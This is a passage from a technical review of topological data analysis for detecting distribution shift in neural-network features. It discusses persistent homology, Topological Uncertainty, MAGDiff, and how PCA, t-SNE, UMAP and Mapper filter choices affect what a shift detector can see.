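For each network, they compared training images, test images and unfamiliar images. They drew a batch of 150 images at random with replacement, computed the persistent homology of its feature vectors, and repeated this 50,000 times for each of the three groups. They also tried batches of 25, 50 and 100. They recorded the average and longest lifetimes and the average birth and death of the components and loops in every batch, looking for what they call topological landmarks of unfamiliar data.

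The clearest landmark was the average lifetime of components. These are the 95% intervals for batches of 150:

| Network | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000–1.118 | 0.996–1.113 | 1.303–1.460 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.452–1.586 | 1.529–1.719 | 2.272–2.460 |

In both cases the interval for unfamiliar images lies entirely above the other two. If the intervals contain the middle 95% of batches, as their width suggests, a threshold of 1.2 would classify at least 97.5% of both familiar and unfamiliar MNIST batches correctly. On CIFAR-10, the test images had slightly longer lifetimes than the training images. A threshold at the top of the training interval, 1.586, falls inside the test interval and would cause many false alarms, so the reference sample has to come from held-out images here too.

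The other landmarks were less useful. The longest component lifetimes overlapped across all three populations. On MNIST they tended to be longer for training images than for unfamiliar ones, probably because of a few extreme outliers in the training set. Loops had short lifetimes everywhere. Datta and colleagues suggest that the batches may have been too small to reveal loops, or that the networks had removed them even from unfamiliar data.

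All components appear at distance zero, so their average lifetime is the average edge length in the minimum spanning tree, which measures how far apart neighbouring feature vectors lie. This average was about 31% higher for unfamiliar images than for test images on MNIST, and about 46% higher on CIFAR-10. Enlarging the whole test cloud by those amounts would have produced the same increases, so the experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs are more spread out in feature space but gives no clear evidence about holes. The average can also stay the same when a group is missing, as in the ring example, where it is 0.518 for both populations.

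Each batch came entirely from one population, so the study did not test mixtures. If 5% of a hospital's patients were of an unfamiliar kind, for example, a batch of 150 would contain about seven or eight of them. Datta and colleagues reason that a set of inputs with complicated topology must consist of unfamiliar points, but their premise implies only that at least some of the points are unfamiliar. They present the result as groundwork for a detector and call for tests on more networks and datasets and with other tools, including Mapper.

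### Persistence entropy in a stream of digits

A hospital that monitors its patients continuously needs a score for each new batch. Basterrech (2024), in *Unsupervised Assessment of Landscape Shifts Based on Persistent Entropy and Topological Preservation*, built such a monitor for streams of MNIST digits, though not from the features of a classifier. It uses a self-organising map, a grid of 10 × 10 cells that learns to place similar images near one another. The first 20% of the stream trains the map. The method then works through the stream in chunks of 50, 100 or 250 images:

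1. Place each image on the map and measure its distances to the centres of the clusters there.
2. Build a persistence diagram for each image from these distances and compute its entropy.
3. Compare the entropies with those of the previous chunk, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of values tends to rank higher than the other.
4. Flag a shift if the p-value is below 0.05.

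Basterrech wanted a detector that ignores translation, rotation and scaling, which would avoid some unnecessary alarms. But a translation in feature space can change a classifier's diagnoses by moving patients' data across the boundary between two of them.

The three test streams had 20,000 images each and alternated between digits with different numbers of holes. Stream A switched between {1, 3, 5, 7}, which have none, and {0, 6, 9}, which have one. Stream B added 2 to the first group and 4 to the second, although people write both digits sometimes with a hole and sometimes without. Stream C also included stretches of 8, which has two holes.

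| Stream | Changes in the stream | Flags, chunks of 50 | Flags, chunks of 100 | Flags, chunks of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 53 | 43 | 40 |
| Expected by chance with no changes | 0 | 16–20 | 8–10 | 3–4 |

The last row is 5% of the number of comparisons, with and without the training part of the stream. In streams A and B, the method raised about as many flags as a test at the 5% level would raise on a stream that never changed. Only stream C shows a clear effect. With chunks of 250, the self-organising map raised 40 flags on that stream, kernel PCA (a non-linear form of principal component analysis) raised 25, and ordinary PCA raised 8. Stream C had 40 changes, but Basterrech counts flags without matching them to the times of the changes, so the 40 flags may include false alarms and the method may have missed some changes.

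The results may be weak partly because the holes are in the pen strokes, while the diagrams come from distances between an image and the cluster centres. The hole in a written 0 therefore won't necessarily appear as a loop in its diagram. Basterrech also notes that the experiments don't separate the map's contribution from the entropy's.

*Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) tracks persistence entropy in the first layer of a network as it learns MNIST. The entropy dropped sharply early in training, stayed at zero while a single feature dominated, then settled at around 0.5. The analysis discarded features with lifetimes below 0.15 before computing the entropy, so these values depend on that cut-off. The paper does not compare two populations of inputs.

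### Topological Uncertainty

The methods above treat inputs as points. An activation graph instead shows how one input passes through the network. Its nodes are the units of two neighbouring layers. The edge from unit i to unit j in the next layer has the weight

$$\left|W(j,i)\,h(i)\right|$$

where h(i) is the activation of unit i and W(j, i) is the learned weight of the connection. A heavy edge is a connection that this particular input uses strongly.

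In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues apply persistent homology to these graphs. They start with each unit as a separate component, add edges from heaviest to lightest, and record an edge's weight whenever it joins two components. The recorded edges form a maximum spanning tree, the heaviest set of edges that connects all the units without closing a loop. All components are present from the start, so they differ only in the weight at which they merge, and the persistence diagram is a sorted list of these weights.

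*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of an activation graph, with two units that feed into three. The learned weights are −1, 2 and 3 from the first unit and 0, 4 and −2 from the second. Each edge's weight in the graph is the absolute value of its learned weight times the unit's activation. If the two activations are 1 and −2, the edges have weights 1, 2 and 3 from the first unit and 0, 8 and 4 from the second. Adding edges from heaviest to lightest, those of weight 8, 4 and 3 each join separate pieces. The edge of weight 2 would close a loop, so the diagram leaves it out, and the edge of weight 1 connects the last unit. The diagram is 8, 4, 3, 1. With activations of 1 and −1, it would be 4, 3, 2, 1.

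Comparing two such lists is easy, because both have the same length N:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(D,D')=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-w_i')^2}$$

For the two lists in the example, the distance is 2.12. To score a new input x, Lacombe and colleagues take its predicted class k and compare its lists with the average lists of the training inputs that the network assigned to k. The Topological Uncertainty, or TU, is the average distance over L layers:

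$$\mathrm{TU}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{Dist}\big(D_\ell(x),\,\bar D_{\ell,k}\big)$$

The score requires no label for the new input and no change to the network. But the sorted lists do not record which connection each weight belongs to, so two inputs that produce the same weights on different connections get the same lists.

In the shift experiment, Lacombe and colleagues took a network trained on MNIST and tested it on 1,000 test digits, 100 from each class, after inverting up to 500 of the 784 pixels in each image at random. As they inverted more pixels, TU rose and accuracy fell sharply, but the network's confidence (its highest class probability) stayed close to 1, so monitoring confidence alone would have missed the shift. When they blurred the digits instead, TU rose again, but confidence also fell with accuracy. The advantage of TU over confidence therefore depends on the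 kind of shift.

They suggest comparing the distribution of TU in each day's data with its usual distribution, but they did not turn this into a test with a measured false-positive rate. They also warn that the link between TU and accuracy, although consistent in their experiments, is not guaranteed without further assumptions about the data.

In other experiments, they used TU to detect individual unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.95 for MNIST digits, 0.66 for photographs of house numbers and 0.57 for textures, which is close to chance. The AUCs for confidence were lower, at 0.58, 0.28 and 0.33 respectively. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones, so confidence was a weak baseline.

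Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a shift is harmful. Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to tell apart one pair of MNIST digits. They then gave all the networks unlabelled images of two digits and ranked the networks by average TU. The five networks with the lowest scores were 14.8 percentage points more accurate on average than the five with the highest. Ranking by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. A perfect ranking would give about 50 points, so TU contained some information about accuracy, but not enough to replace labels.

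### MAGDiff

Four of the same researchers later worked on MAGDiff, short for Mean Activation Graph Difference, which compares the graphs directly and computes no topology. Let G(x) be the table of edge weights for input x, this time with their signs, and let Ḡₖ be the average table for training inputs of class k. MAGDiff gives each input one number per class:

$$\mathrm{MAGDiff}(x)_k=\lVert G(x)-\bar G_k\rVert_2$$

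The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of the table is a learned weight times an activation, and the learned weights are the same for every input, so the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MAGDiff}(x)_k^2=\sum_i c_i^2\,\big(h(i)-\bar h_k(i)\big)^2,\qquad c_i^2=\sum_j W(j,i)^2$$

where h̄ₖ is the average activation vector for class k. MAGDiff is therefore a distance in feature space from the input to the centre of each class, in which units with strong outgoing connections count for more.

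Arnal and colleagues tested for a shift by comparing the distribution of each number in a clean sample with that in a shifted sample. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a Bonferroni correction for the ten classes. They ran the same tests on the network's class probabilities as a baseline, because Rabanser and colleagues had found that this method performed best on average.

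The experiments covered five image datasets and three kinds of shift: added noise, blur, and a mixture of rotation, translation, zoom and shear. Each shift was applied at six strengths and to 25%, 50% or all of the images. Each setting was tested on 1,500 pairs of samples, and the test's power is the fraction of those pairs for which it reported a shift. The table gives the power for MNIST with 100 images per sample, half of them shifted, using the last layer.

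| Shift | Method | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | MAGDiff | 29.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Noise | Class probabilities | 0.1% | 17.6% | 98.9% |
| Blur | MAGDiff | 4.3% | 63.1% | 92.4% |
| Blur | Class probabilities | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Rotation, translation, zoom and shear | MAGDiff | 32.7% | 78.5% | 98.9% |
| Rotation, translation, zoom and shear | Class probabilities | 0.1% | 11.5% | 86.3% |

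Averaged over all settings, MAGDiff had a power of 41% with 100 images and 80% with 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for the class probabilities. The false-positive rate stayed below 5%. On Fashion-MNIST, the class probabilities had slightly more power than MAGDiff applied to the last layer (46% against 45%), but MAGDiff reached 54% when applied two layers earlier. This fits the idea that later layers discard information a classifier doesn't need.

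Part of the gap on MNIST may come from the baseline's calibration. At the 5% level, the baseline detected a shift in 0.1% or fewer of the weakly shifted comparisons, so it was much more conservative than necessary. A permutation test on both sets of numbers would give a fairer comparison.

MAGDiff can also raise an alarm when the model is not doing worse. It reliably detected blur on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although the blur hardly changed the networks' accuracy.

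Arnal and colleagues tried replacing the matrix norm with TU, but dropped the idea because early results showed no gain from the extra complexity. MAGDiff also did not improve on class probabilities for detecting label shift. The strongest evidence that activation graphs can detect shift therefore comes from a method that uses no topology.

Datta and colleagues point out a further limitation of activation graphs. Each graph covers two neighbouring layers, so it leaves out skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and are common in modern networks. ResNet18 has skip connections, and Arnal and colleagues used only its final layer, which is its single dense layer.

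### A significance test for Bayesian networks

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend TU to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. They draw m sets of weights, pass the same input through each resulting network, and build the sorted lists of edge weights as before. Their score, the predictive topological uncertainty, measures how much the lists vary:

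$$\mathrm{pTU}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Dist}\big(D_\ell^{(i)}(x),\,\bar D_\ell(x)\big)^2$$

Here D̄ is the average of the m lists for this input. The original TU measures how far an input's lists lie from those of the training data, while the new score measures how much the input's lists differ between networks that all fit the training data.

Yeh and Yang use the distribution of this score over a sample to test for covariate shift, going further than the monitoring that Lacombe and colleagues proposed. They report that the test is effective. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the network and its training data, the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions is at most a constant times the distance between the two input distributions. A difference between the score distributions therefore implies a shift in the inputs, but not the reverse.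 To use this method, a hospital with an ordinary network would first have to approximate a distribution over the network's weights, and every prediction would then require m passes through the network and m sets of spanning trees.

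## Dimensionality reduction before the topology is computed

Feature vectors often have hundreds of coordinates, and many analysts reduce them to a few before building a Mapper graph or a persistence diagram. The reduced points can replace the feature space for all later distances and clustering, or they can supply only the filter values while clustering still uses the original distances. Côté-Allard and colleagues did both with their muscle signals, using principal component analysis (PCA) for the coordinates and t-SNE for the filter. Replacing the space is riskier because later steps cannot recover distances lost in the reduction.

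### The ring on a line

The earlier ring graphs used the horizontal coordinate as the filter, with clustering in the plane. If the analyst instead projects every point onto the horizontal axis and clusters there, the points at 60° and 300° both lie at 0.5, and those at 90° and 270° both lie at 0. Neighbouring positions on the axis are at most 0.5 apart, less than the linkage distance of 0.6, so every slice contains a single cluster.

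| Slice, left to right | Reference points | Target points | Target share if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 44% |

The reference and the target both give a path of four nodes and three edges, so the graph's structure does not show the missing arc. The counts still differ, but less clearly than in the plane, where two pooled nodes had no target points. On the line, the top of the ring shares its nodes with the bottom, and the lowest target share is 33%, against 43% overall. Persistent homology cannot find the loop either, because points on a line never form one at any distance threshold.

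PCA would project onto this same axis. The 21 pooled points have a variance of 0.55 horizontally and 0.44 vertically, so reducing them to one dimension keeps the horizontal coordinate and discards the vertical one, which shows the gap.

### Why analysts reduce the data

The main reason is distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high-dimensional data to become nearly equal. Suppose the ring lies in a space of d dimensions, and each coordinate of each point has independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ. The average squared distance between two noisy points is

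$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x_i+\varepsilon_i)-(x_j+\varepsilon_j)\rVert^2=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+2\sigma^2 d$$

With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, the noise adds 6.25 to every squared distance. The distance between neighbours on the ring grows from 0.52 to about 2.55, and the distance between opposite points grows from 2 to about 3.20. The ratio of the larger distance to the smaller therefore falls from almost 4 to 1.25.

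Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) measured the effect in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, using 1,000 points from a circle with this much noise. In about 30 dimensions or more, persistent homology with Euclidean distances did not find the loop. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, and the hole fills too early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the loop appears so late that it cannot be distinguished from the accidental loops.

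Kaleche looked for the same problem in real text embeddings. The test compared the loops in a sample of 384-dimensional vectors with those in a Gaussian cloud of the same covariance, which has no real holes. The median p-value was about 0.95, so the text vectors showed no more loop structure than the Gaussian cloud. After PCA to about eight dimensions, samples that mixed several topics showed a signal, with a median p-value of 0.03. Eight was the estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. However, 160 components were needed to capture 90% of the variance, so eight give only a partial view of the data.

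A second experiment complicates the advice to reduce. Kaleche made a stream of 1,024-dimensional embeddings less varied, restored its original mean and covariance, and tried to detect the change after PCA to different dimensions. With the first persistence landscape as the score, the AUC rose with every increase in dimension until it reached 1.00:

| Dimensions kept | 5 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
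| AUC of the first landscape | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Total persistence already reached 0.97 at nine dimensions, so the poor result there was mostly due to the landscape rather than the reduction. Repeated runs at nine dimensions gave the landscape AUCs between 0.64 and 0.75, so small differences in the table mean little. In this setting, the comparison with a Gaussian cloud was not significant at any dimension tested from 9 to 50, though Kaleche notes that it had low power. The preprint, which did not test UMAP, concludes that the first experiment supports reducing to the intrinsic dimension but that detection does not require it.

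*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) applied PCA with rescaled components before computing persistence diagrams. This made the diagrams more consistent but did not remove the effect of high dimension. Damrich and colleagues object that the method requires the true dimension, which analysts rarely know.

They recommend changing the distance instead. Their approach joins each point to its nearest neighbours and imagines a walker moving at random along the links. If pₜ(i, k) is the probability that a walker starting at point i is at point k after t steps, the diffusion distance is

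$$d_t(i,j)=\sqrt{\Big(\sum_k \deg(k)\Big)\sum_k\frac{\big(p_t(i,k)-p_t(j,k)\big)^2}{\deg(k)}}$$

where deg(k) is the number of links at k. Two points are close if walkers from both tend to reach the same places. A single stray link across the ring barely changes this distance, because few walkers take it. Diffusion distance and a related measure, effective resistance, both found the circle in 50 dimensions. On six single-cell datasets with known loops, these distances did better on average than t-SNE or UMAP, which in turn did better than Euclidean distance. The experiments looked for known loops in one population at a time, so they do not show how well the distances detect a shift.

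### What PCA keeps

PCA subtracts the mean and keeps each point's coordinates along the k perpendicular directions in which the data vary most:

$$z=V_k^{\top}(x-\bar x)$$

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the rest, which can shorten distances between points but never lengthen them. It can therefore merge two groups or close a hole, but it cannot split a group that single linkage joins at a given distance threshold δ. It can also create a loop, because an open coil projected along its axis becomes a closed ring. PCA also removes any shift along the low-variance directions it drops, even if the shift is consistent.

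PCA is relatively good at keeping outliers apart from other points. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) applied PCA and t-SNE to records of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users away from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. However, when there are many outliers, they can dominate PCA's components, which then capture little of the structure of the other points.

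### How t-SNE changes distances and density

t-SNE tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. It first gives point i a set of neighbour probabilities,

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

and chooses σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. It then moves points around a plane until similarities there match the averaged probabilities as closely as possible.

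Because each point has its own σᵢ, the map loses information about density. If every distance in a cloud grows tenfold, every σᵢ also grows tenfold and the probabilities stay the same. Datta and colleagues found wider spacing among unfamiliar images than among familiar ones. If that difference were a uniform enlargement, running t-SNE separately on the two sets would erase it. On a joint map, points in a sparse group get wider neighbourhoods than points in a crowded group, so the two groups can look similarly dense.

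The formula also explains why t-SNE can show false clusters. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. If two groups have distances of 1 within each group and 3 between them, adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now barely distinguishable by distance, but t-SNE can draw the same well-separated clusters.

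Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1%, which produced very different maps. They constructed these inputs to mislead t-SNE, so the results show that false clusters are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

The same cancellation can be useful because high-dimensional noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance (6.25 in the ring example), which has little effect on t-SNE. This helps explain why Damrich and colleagues could see the circle on a t-SNE map when Euclidean persistent homology missed it. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, also prove that t-SNE recovers clusters that are far enough apart. However, *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021)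 finds that real datasets often violate the assumptions behind such proofs, and gives examples in which t-SNE hides clear clusters. The presence or absence of a cluster on the map doesn't establish whether one exists in feature space.

t-SNE may also hide unusual patients. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot place a single point farther from a large cloud than about 3.3 times the cloud's width, however far away the point was originally. In one experiment, they used language-model embeddings of 2,225 news articles on five topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not disturb the topic clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them, but only 220 points in positions chosen to cause damage halved the score for how well the topics separated. An ordinary target population would rarely contain points placed like that, but the absorption of distant outliers is a serious concern for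 shift detection. A large new group could end up inside the reference clusters, as the texture images did on the earlier t-SNE plot of CIFAR-10 features.

### UMAP and self-organising maps

UMAP also starts from a graph of nearest neighbours. It pulls linked points together on the plane and pushes other points apart, so it preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP, like t-SNE, drew clear clusters from nearly uniform distances, though adding a single point disrupted its output less.

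UMAP can also break a connected shape. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) applied it to points from one long, flat strip, and some of the maps had knots or separate pieces. A topological score computed from a map with separate pieces would be based on several components where the data had one. Running the optimisation for longer can repair these errors, so an analyst should check whether the number of pieces changes with more steps.

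A self-organising map takes a different approach. It has a grid of cells, each with a position rᵢ on the grid and a vector wᵢ in the original space. For each training input x, the algorithm finds the cell v whose vector is nearest and moves the vectors of v and its grid neighbours towards x:

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,h\big(\lVert r_v-r_i\rVert\big)\,(x-w_i)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and h shrinks as the grid distance from v grows. Similar inputs usually end up in the same or nearby cells, but one step on the grid can represent a short distance in one region and a long one in another. Every new input has a nearest cell, even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

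In *A Self-Organizing Clustering System for Unsupervised Distribution Shift Detection*, Basterrech, Clemmensen and Rubino (2024) keep an input's distances to all 100 cells of a self-organising map, rather than only its grid position, and use the average distance as a score. In streams that switched between ordinary MNIST digits and digits altered to fool a classifier, this gave a much clearer signal than PCA or kernel PCA. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reduction, however, because the PCA methods used histograms or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on projected points instead of average distances. The experiment also used raw inputs instead of network features.

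### Random seeds

t-SNE and UMAP improve an initial layout step by step, and different starting layouts can lead to different maps. This matters less for topology if the clusters only move around than if they split or merge. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) shows the milder problem. On single-cell data from a lupus study, random starts kept the main clusters recognisable but changed their relative positions. In *CosMAP* (2026), which presents another reduction method, five random starts on MNIST changed which clusters separated and which split into several parts. Those changes would alter β₀ even though the data stayed the same.

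*The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) reports that UMAP often fails to form clusters after a random start. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) also found that random starts gave much worse maps, even after the optimisation had converged. According to the review *Statistical embedding* (2021), Kobak and Linderman traced UMAP's supposed advantage in preserving large-scale structure to its better default starting layout, and t-SNE did equally well with the same kind of start.

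By contrast, *GiDR-DUN; Gradient Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) found no clear difference in quality between random and structured starting layouts. The disagreement may partly come from how quality was measured. In *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE*, average quality scores barely changed with the starting layout, although the clusters visibly moved. For text data, *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) found that t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods most consistently across seeds, while UMAP preserved the overall layout most consistently.

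Fixing the seed or starting from PCA makes a map reproducible but doesn't remove its errors, which recur in every run.

### Finding unusual X-rays with UMAP

Reduction can still reveal what other checks have missed. Islam and Fleischer (2024), in *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets Using UMAP*, passed chest X-rays through DenseNet-121, a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced its last-layer features to two dimensions. Most images fell into large clusters according to the direction of the X-ray beam. Islam and Fleischer then inspected the small clusters around the large ones.

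In ChestX-ray14, which should contain only frontal images, they found 92 images taken from the side. Another small cluster contained 46 images of one patient and one of another. In CheXpert, a second collection of chest X-rays, separate clusters contained 107 images with block-shaped artefacts, 88 with vertical artefacts and 19 that showed only noise.

The researchers compared methods using the 88 images with vertical artefacts. PCA, t-SNE and two other reductions scattered these images among the ordinary ones. But the comparison favours UMAP because the researchers chose a group that UMAP had already revealed, so the test could not include a group that only PCA would reveal. They also do not estimate how many faulty images UMAP missed.

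The result also depended on the network. UMAP scattered the same 88 images when the features came from networks trained on chest X-rays. This agrees with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that a classifier's features can lose information irrelevant to its task.

In a more targeted search, Islam and Fleischer mixed 100 chest X-rays into 5,106 images labelled as fingers. Two of the "finger" images joined the chest cluster, and both showed chests. Adding known examples can therefore help find a suspected kind of labelling error. These experiments did not test whether two populations differed, but an analyst could use the same approach to describe patients in a region that a separate test had flagged.

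### Which population to fit

When comparing two hospitals, an analyst can fit the reduction on the reference, on the pooled data or on each population separately. Suppose the reference ring lies flat in three-dimensional space, and the target is a complete copy five units above it. PCA to two dimensions gives three different comparisons:

| PCA fitted on | Reduced points | Visible change |
|---|---|---|
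| Reference only | Two identical rings in the same place | None |
| Pooled data | Two parallel lines, 5 apart | The shift, but both holes have vanished |
| Each population separately | Two identical rings, perhaps rotated | None |

The reference does not vary in height, so PCA fitted to the reference discards height and therefore the shift. A reference fit suits monitoring because the coordinates stay fixed, but the analyst should also track each target point's distance from the subspace that PCA kept. In this example, that distance would be 5 for every target point and 0 for every reference point. A reference fit is harder with t-SNE, which finds positions by optimisation and gives no formula for placing new patients.

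In the pooled fit, height has the largest variance, 6.25, so PCA keeps it and one horizontal direction. The shift is obvious, but including the target data changes the axes enough to flatten the reference ring. Like the pooled graph, a pooled fit can stay fixed during a permutation test.

Pooled maps can hide differences between hospitals. In *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2025) coloured UMAP maps of lung-tissue features by which of five hospitals the tissue came from. For one network, the hospitals overlapped heavily on the map, but a linear classifier trained on the original features still identified the hospital 34% of the time, against 20% by chance. For another network, the hospitals separated more clearly and the classifier reached 63.2%. The researchers also found the two networks' maps hard to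 compare directly because the maps differed in shape and number of clusters.

Some methods remove population differences on purpose. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE*, for instance, aligns batches of cells to remove technical differences between them. This helps when comparing cell types, but it could erase the shift that a hospital wants to detect.

Fitting PCA separately to the reference and the target is the most dangerous choice. It removes any difference in position, because PCA subtracts each population's own mean, and it can also remove a difference in orientation. If the reference is a long ellipse pointing east and the target is the same ellipse pointing north, the separate fits turn both onto the same first axis.

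Fitting PCA separately to each sample can also create a false difference. Suppose the points form two groups at −1 and 1 horizontally and spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73 vertically. Both directions have a variance of 1, so sampling noise determines which one a one-dimensional PCA keeps. It may keep the horizontal direction in one sample, showing two groups, and the vertical direction in another sample from the same population, showing one. An analyst would then wrongly report that the population's β₀ had changed.

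These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Comparing the three fitting choices on the same network features would be more informative. Kaleche's preprint describes reducing each window of 200 embeddings, which suggests a separate fit for each window, but it does not specify which data determined the components.

### Checking the result

An analyst can test how much a result depends on the reduction before trusting it:

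1. List the settings before examining the target. Include the original features without reduction, PCA at several dimensions on either side of the estimated intrinsic dimension, and at least one non-linear method with several seeds.
2. Draw held-out reference patients and split them at random into two halves, each the same size as the target sample.
3. For each setting, compare the two halves using the same topological score and the same fitting rule as in the real comparison. Repeat this with many random splits.
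4. For each setting, compare the target with a reference half.
5. Report every result, including the settings that showed no difference.

The two halves come from the same population, so any difference between them is due to sampling or to the method. If a UMAP setting often finds three components in one half and four in the other, the same difference between the hospitals is not evidence of a shift. If the target differs from the reference much more than the halves differ from each other across most dimensions and seeds, the reduction is less likely to explain the difference. Agreement between settings is not conclusive, though, because they may all discard the same direction.

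These comparisons do not give a p-value by themselves, and a formal test must account for the number of settings. For example, there are 14 settings if the analyst runs the original features once, PCA with three different output dimensions, and UMAP with two different output dimensions and five seeds for each. As with the nodes of the pooled graph, the analyst can use the largest standardised score across all 14 as the permutation statistic. For every shuffle, the analyst must repeat all 14 comparisons and any fit that depends on the population labels.

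## How the choice of filter decides what can be seen

Mapper can separate two points because their filter values are too far apart for any interval to contain both, or because they share an interval but no chain of close neighbours within it connects them. If a difference between populations affects neither the filter values nor the clustering, the nodes and edges stay the same.

The ring gives an extreme example when the filter is the distance from its centre. All twelve reference points then form a single node, as they did with the L2 norm. The nine target points form an unbroken chain around the rest of the ring, so they also form one node. Pooling the populations doesn't help, because the single node's target share is 9/21 (43%), the same as the overall share. With the horizontal coordinate as the filter, the same points gave two nodes with no target points.

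The vertical coordinate falls between these two cases. With the same four intervals, the pooled graph is again a loop of six nodes, but the top slice now includes the points at 30° and 150°, which the target still has. The top node therefore has a target share of 2/7, or 29%, instead of 0%. Turning the filter by 90° weakens the evidence even though the data, cover and clustering stay the same.

### Common filters and their blind spots

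*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), a study of text embeddings, notes that a filter can be any function the analyst defines. The table gives the values of five filters on the reference ring, the same ring without its top three points, and a complete ring five units to the right.

| Filter | Reference | Top missing | Moved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal coordinate | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 4 to 6 |
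| Distance from the original centre | 1 | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| Mean distance to the rest of the same population | 1.38 | 1.17 to 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Number of neighbours within 0.6 in the same population | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Distance to the nearest reference point | 0 | 0 | 3 to 5 |

A principal component filter assigns each point its position along one PCA direction. It shows movement along that direction and groups that appear or vanish at either end. A shift at right angles to that direction doesn't change the filter values, so only the clustering can reveal it, as happens when the top of the ring disappears. As before, the values are comparable only if the same PCA fit is used for both populations.

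Eccentricity measures how far a point lies from the others. Carrière and colleagues define it as the largest distance to any other point, while *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) uses the mean:

$$e(x_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} d(x_i,x_k)$$

Eccentricity exposes outlying groups and changes in spread. Points on opposite sides of a cloud can have the same eccentricity, so separating them depends on the clustering. A point's value also depends on the rest of the sample. A patient at the bottom of the ring drops from 1.38 to 1.17 when the top disappears, even though that patient's features stay the same. An analyst who saw only the drop might wrongly attribute it to a change in those features.

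Carrière and colleagues note that analysts often prefer filters that do not depend on rotation or translation. Such filters can miss a shift. For example, if a new scanner adds a constant offset to every feature vector, the eccentricities within each population stay the same. Using each point's mean distance to the reference as the filter would reveal the offset, but that distance is the same everywhere on the ring, so the filter would not show that the top is missing.

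A filter can also measure the distance to the nearest member of a fixed reference set R:

$$f(x)=\min_{r\in R}\lVert x-r\rVert$$

Using each patient's distance to the nearest patient in a reference set R as the filter exposes new groups and offsets, but it can't show that a group has disappeared or become rarer, since the remaining target patients still resemble reference patients. Values for reference and target patients are comparable if R contains none of the patients on the graph. Otherwise each reference patient in R is at distance zero from itself, and even an unshifted target looks farther away. A single outlier in R can make a new group look close to the reference data. The distance to a measure, which Carrière and colleagues recommend for noisy data, reduces this problem by averaging over several nearest neighbours.

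*Homology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Adaptive Mapper and Landmark Isomap* (2026) uses the distance from one fixed point, measured along the data. If the fixed point is at 0° on the ring, the point at 150° is five steps away over the top in the reference and seven steps away around the bottom in the target. This filter reveals the gap, but it again changes the values of patients whose features are the same. The L2 norm, which several of the network studies used, has values that are comparable across populations, but it misses any change of direction that preserves length.

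The network's own output is another option. For class k, the usual formula turns the raw class scores z into a probability:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

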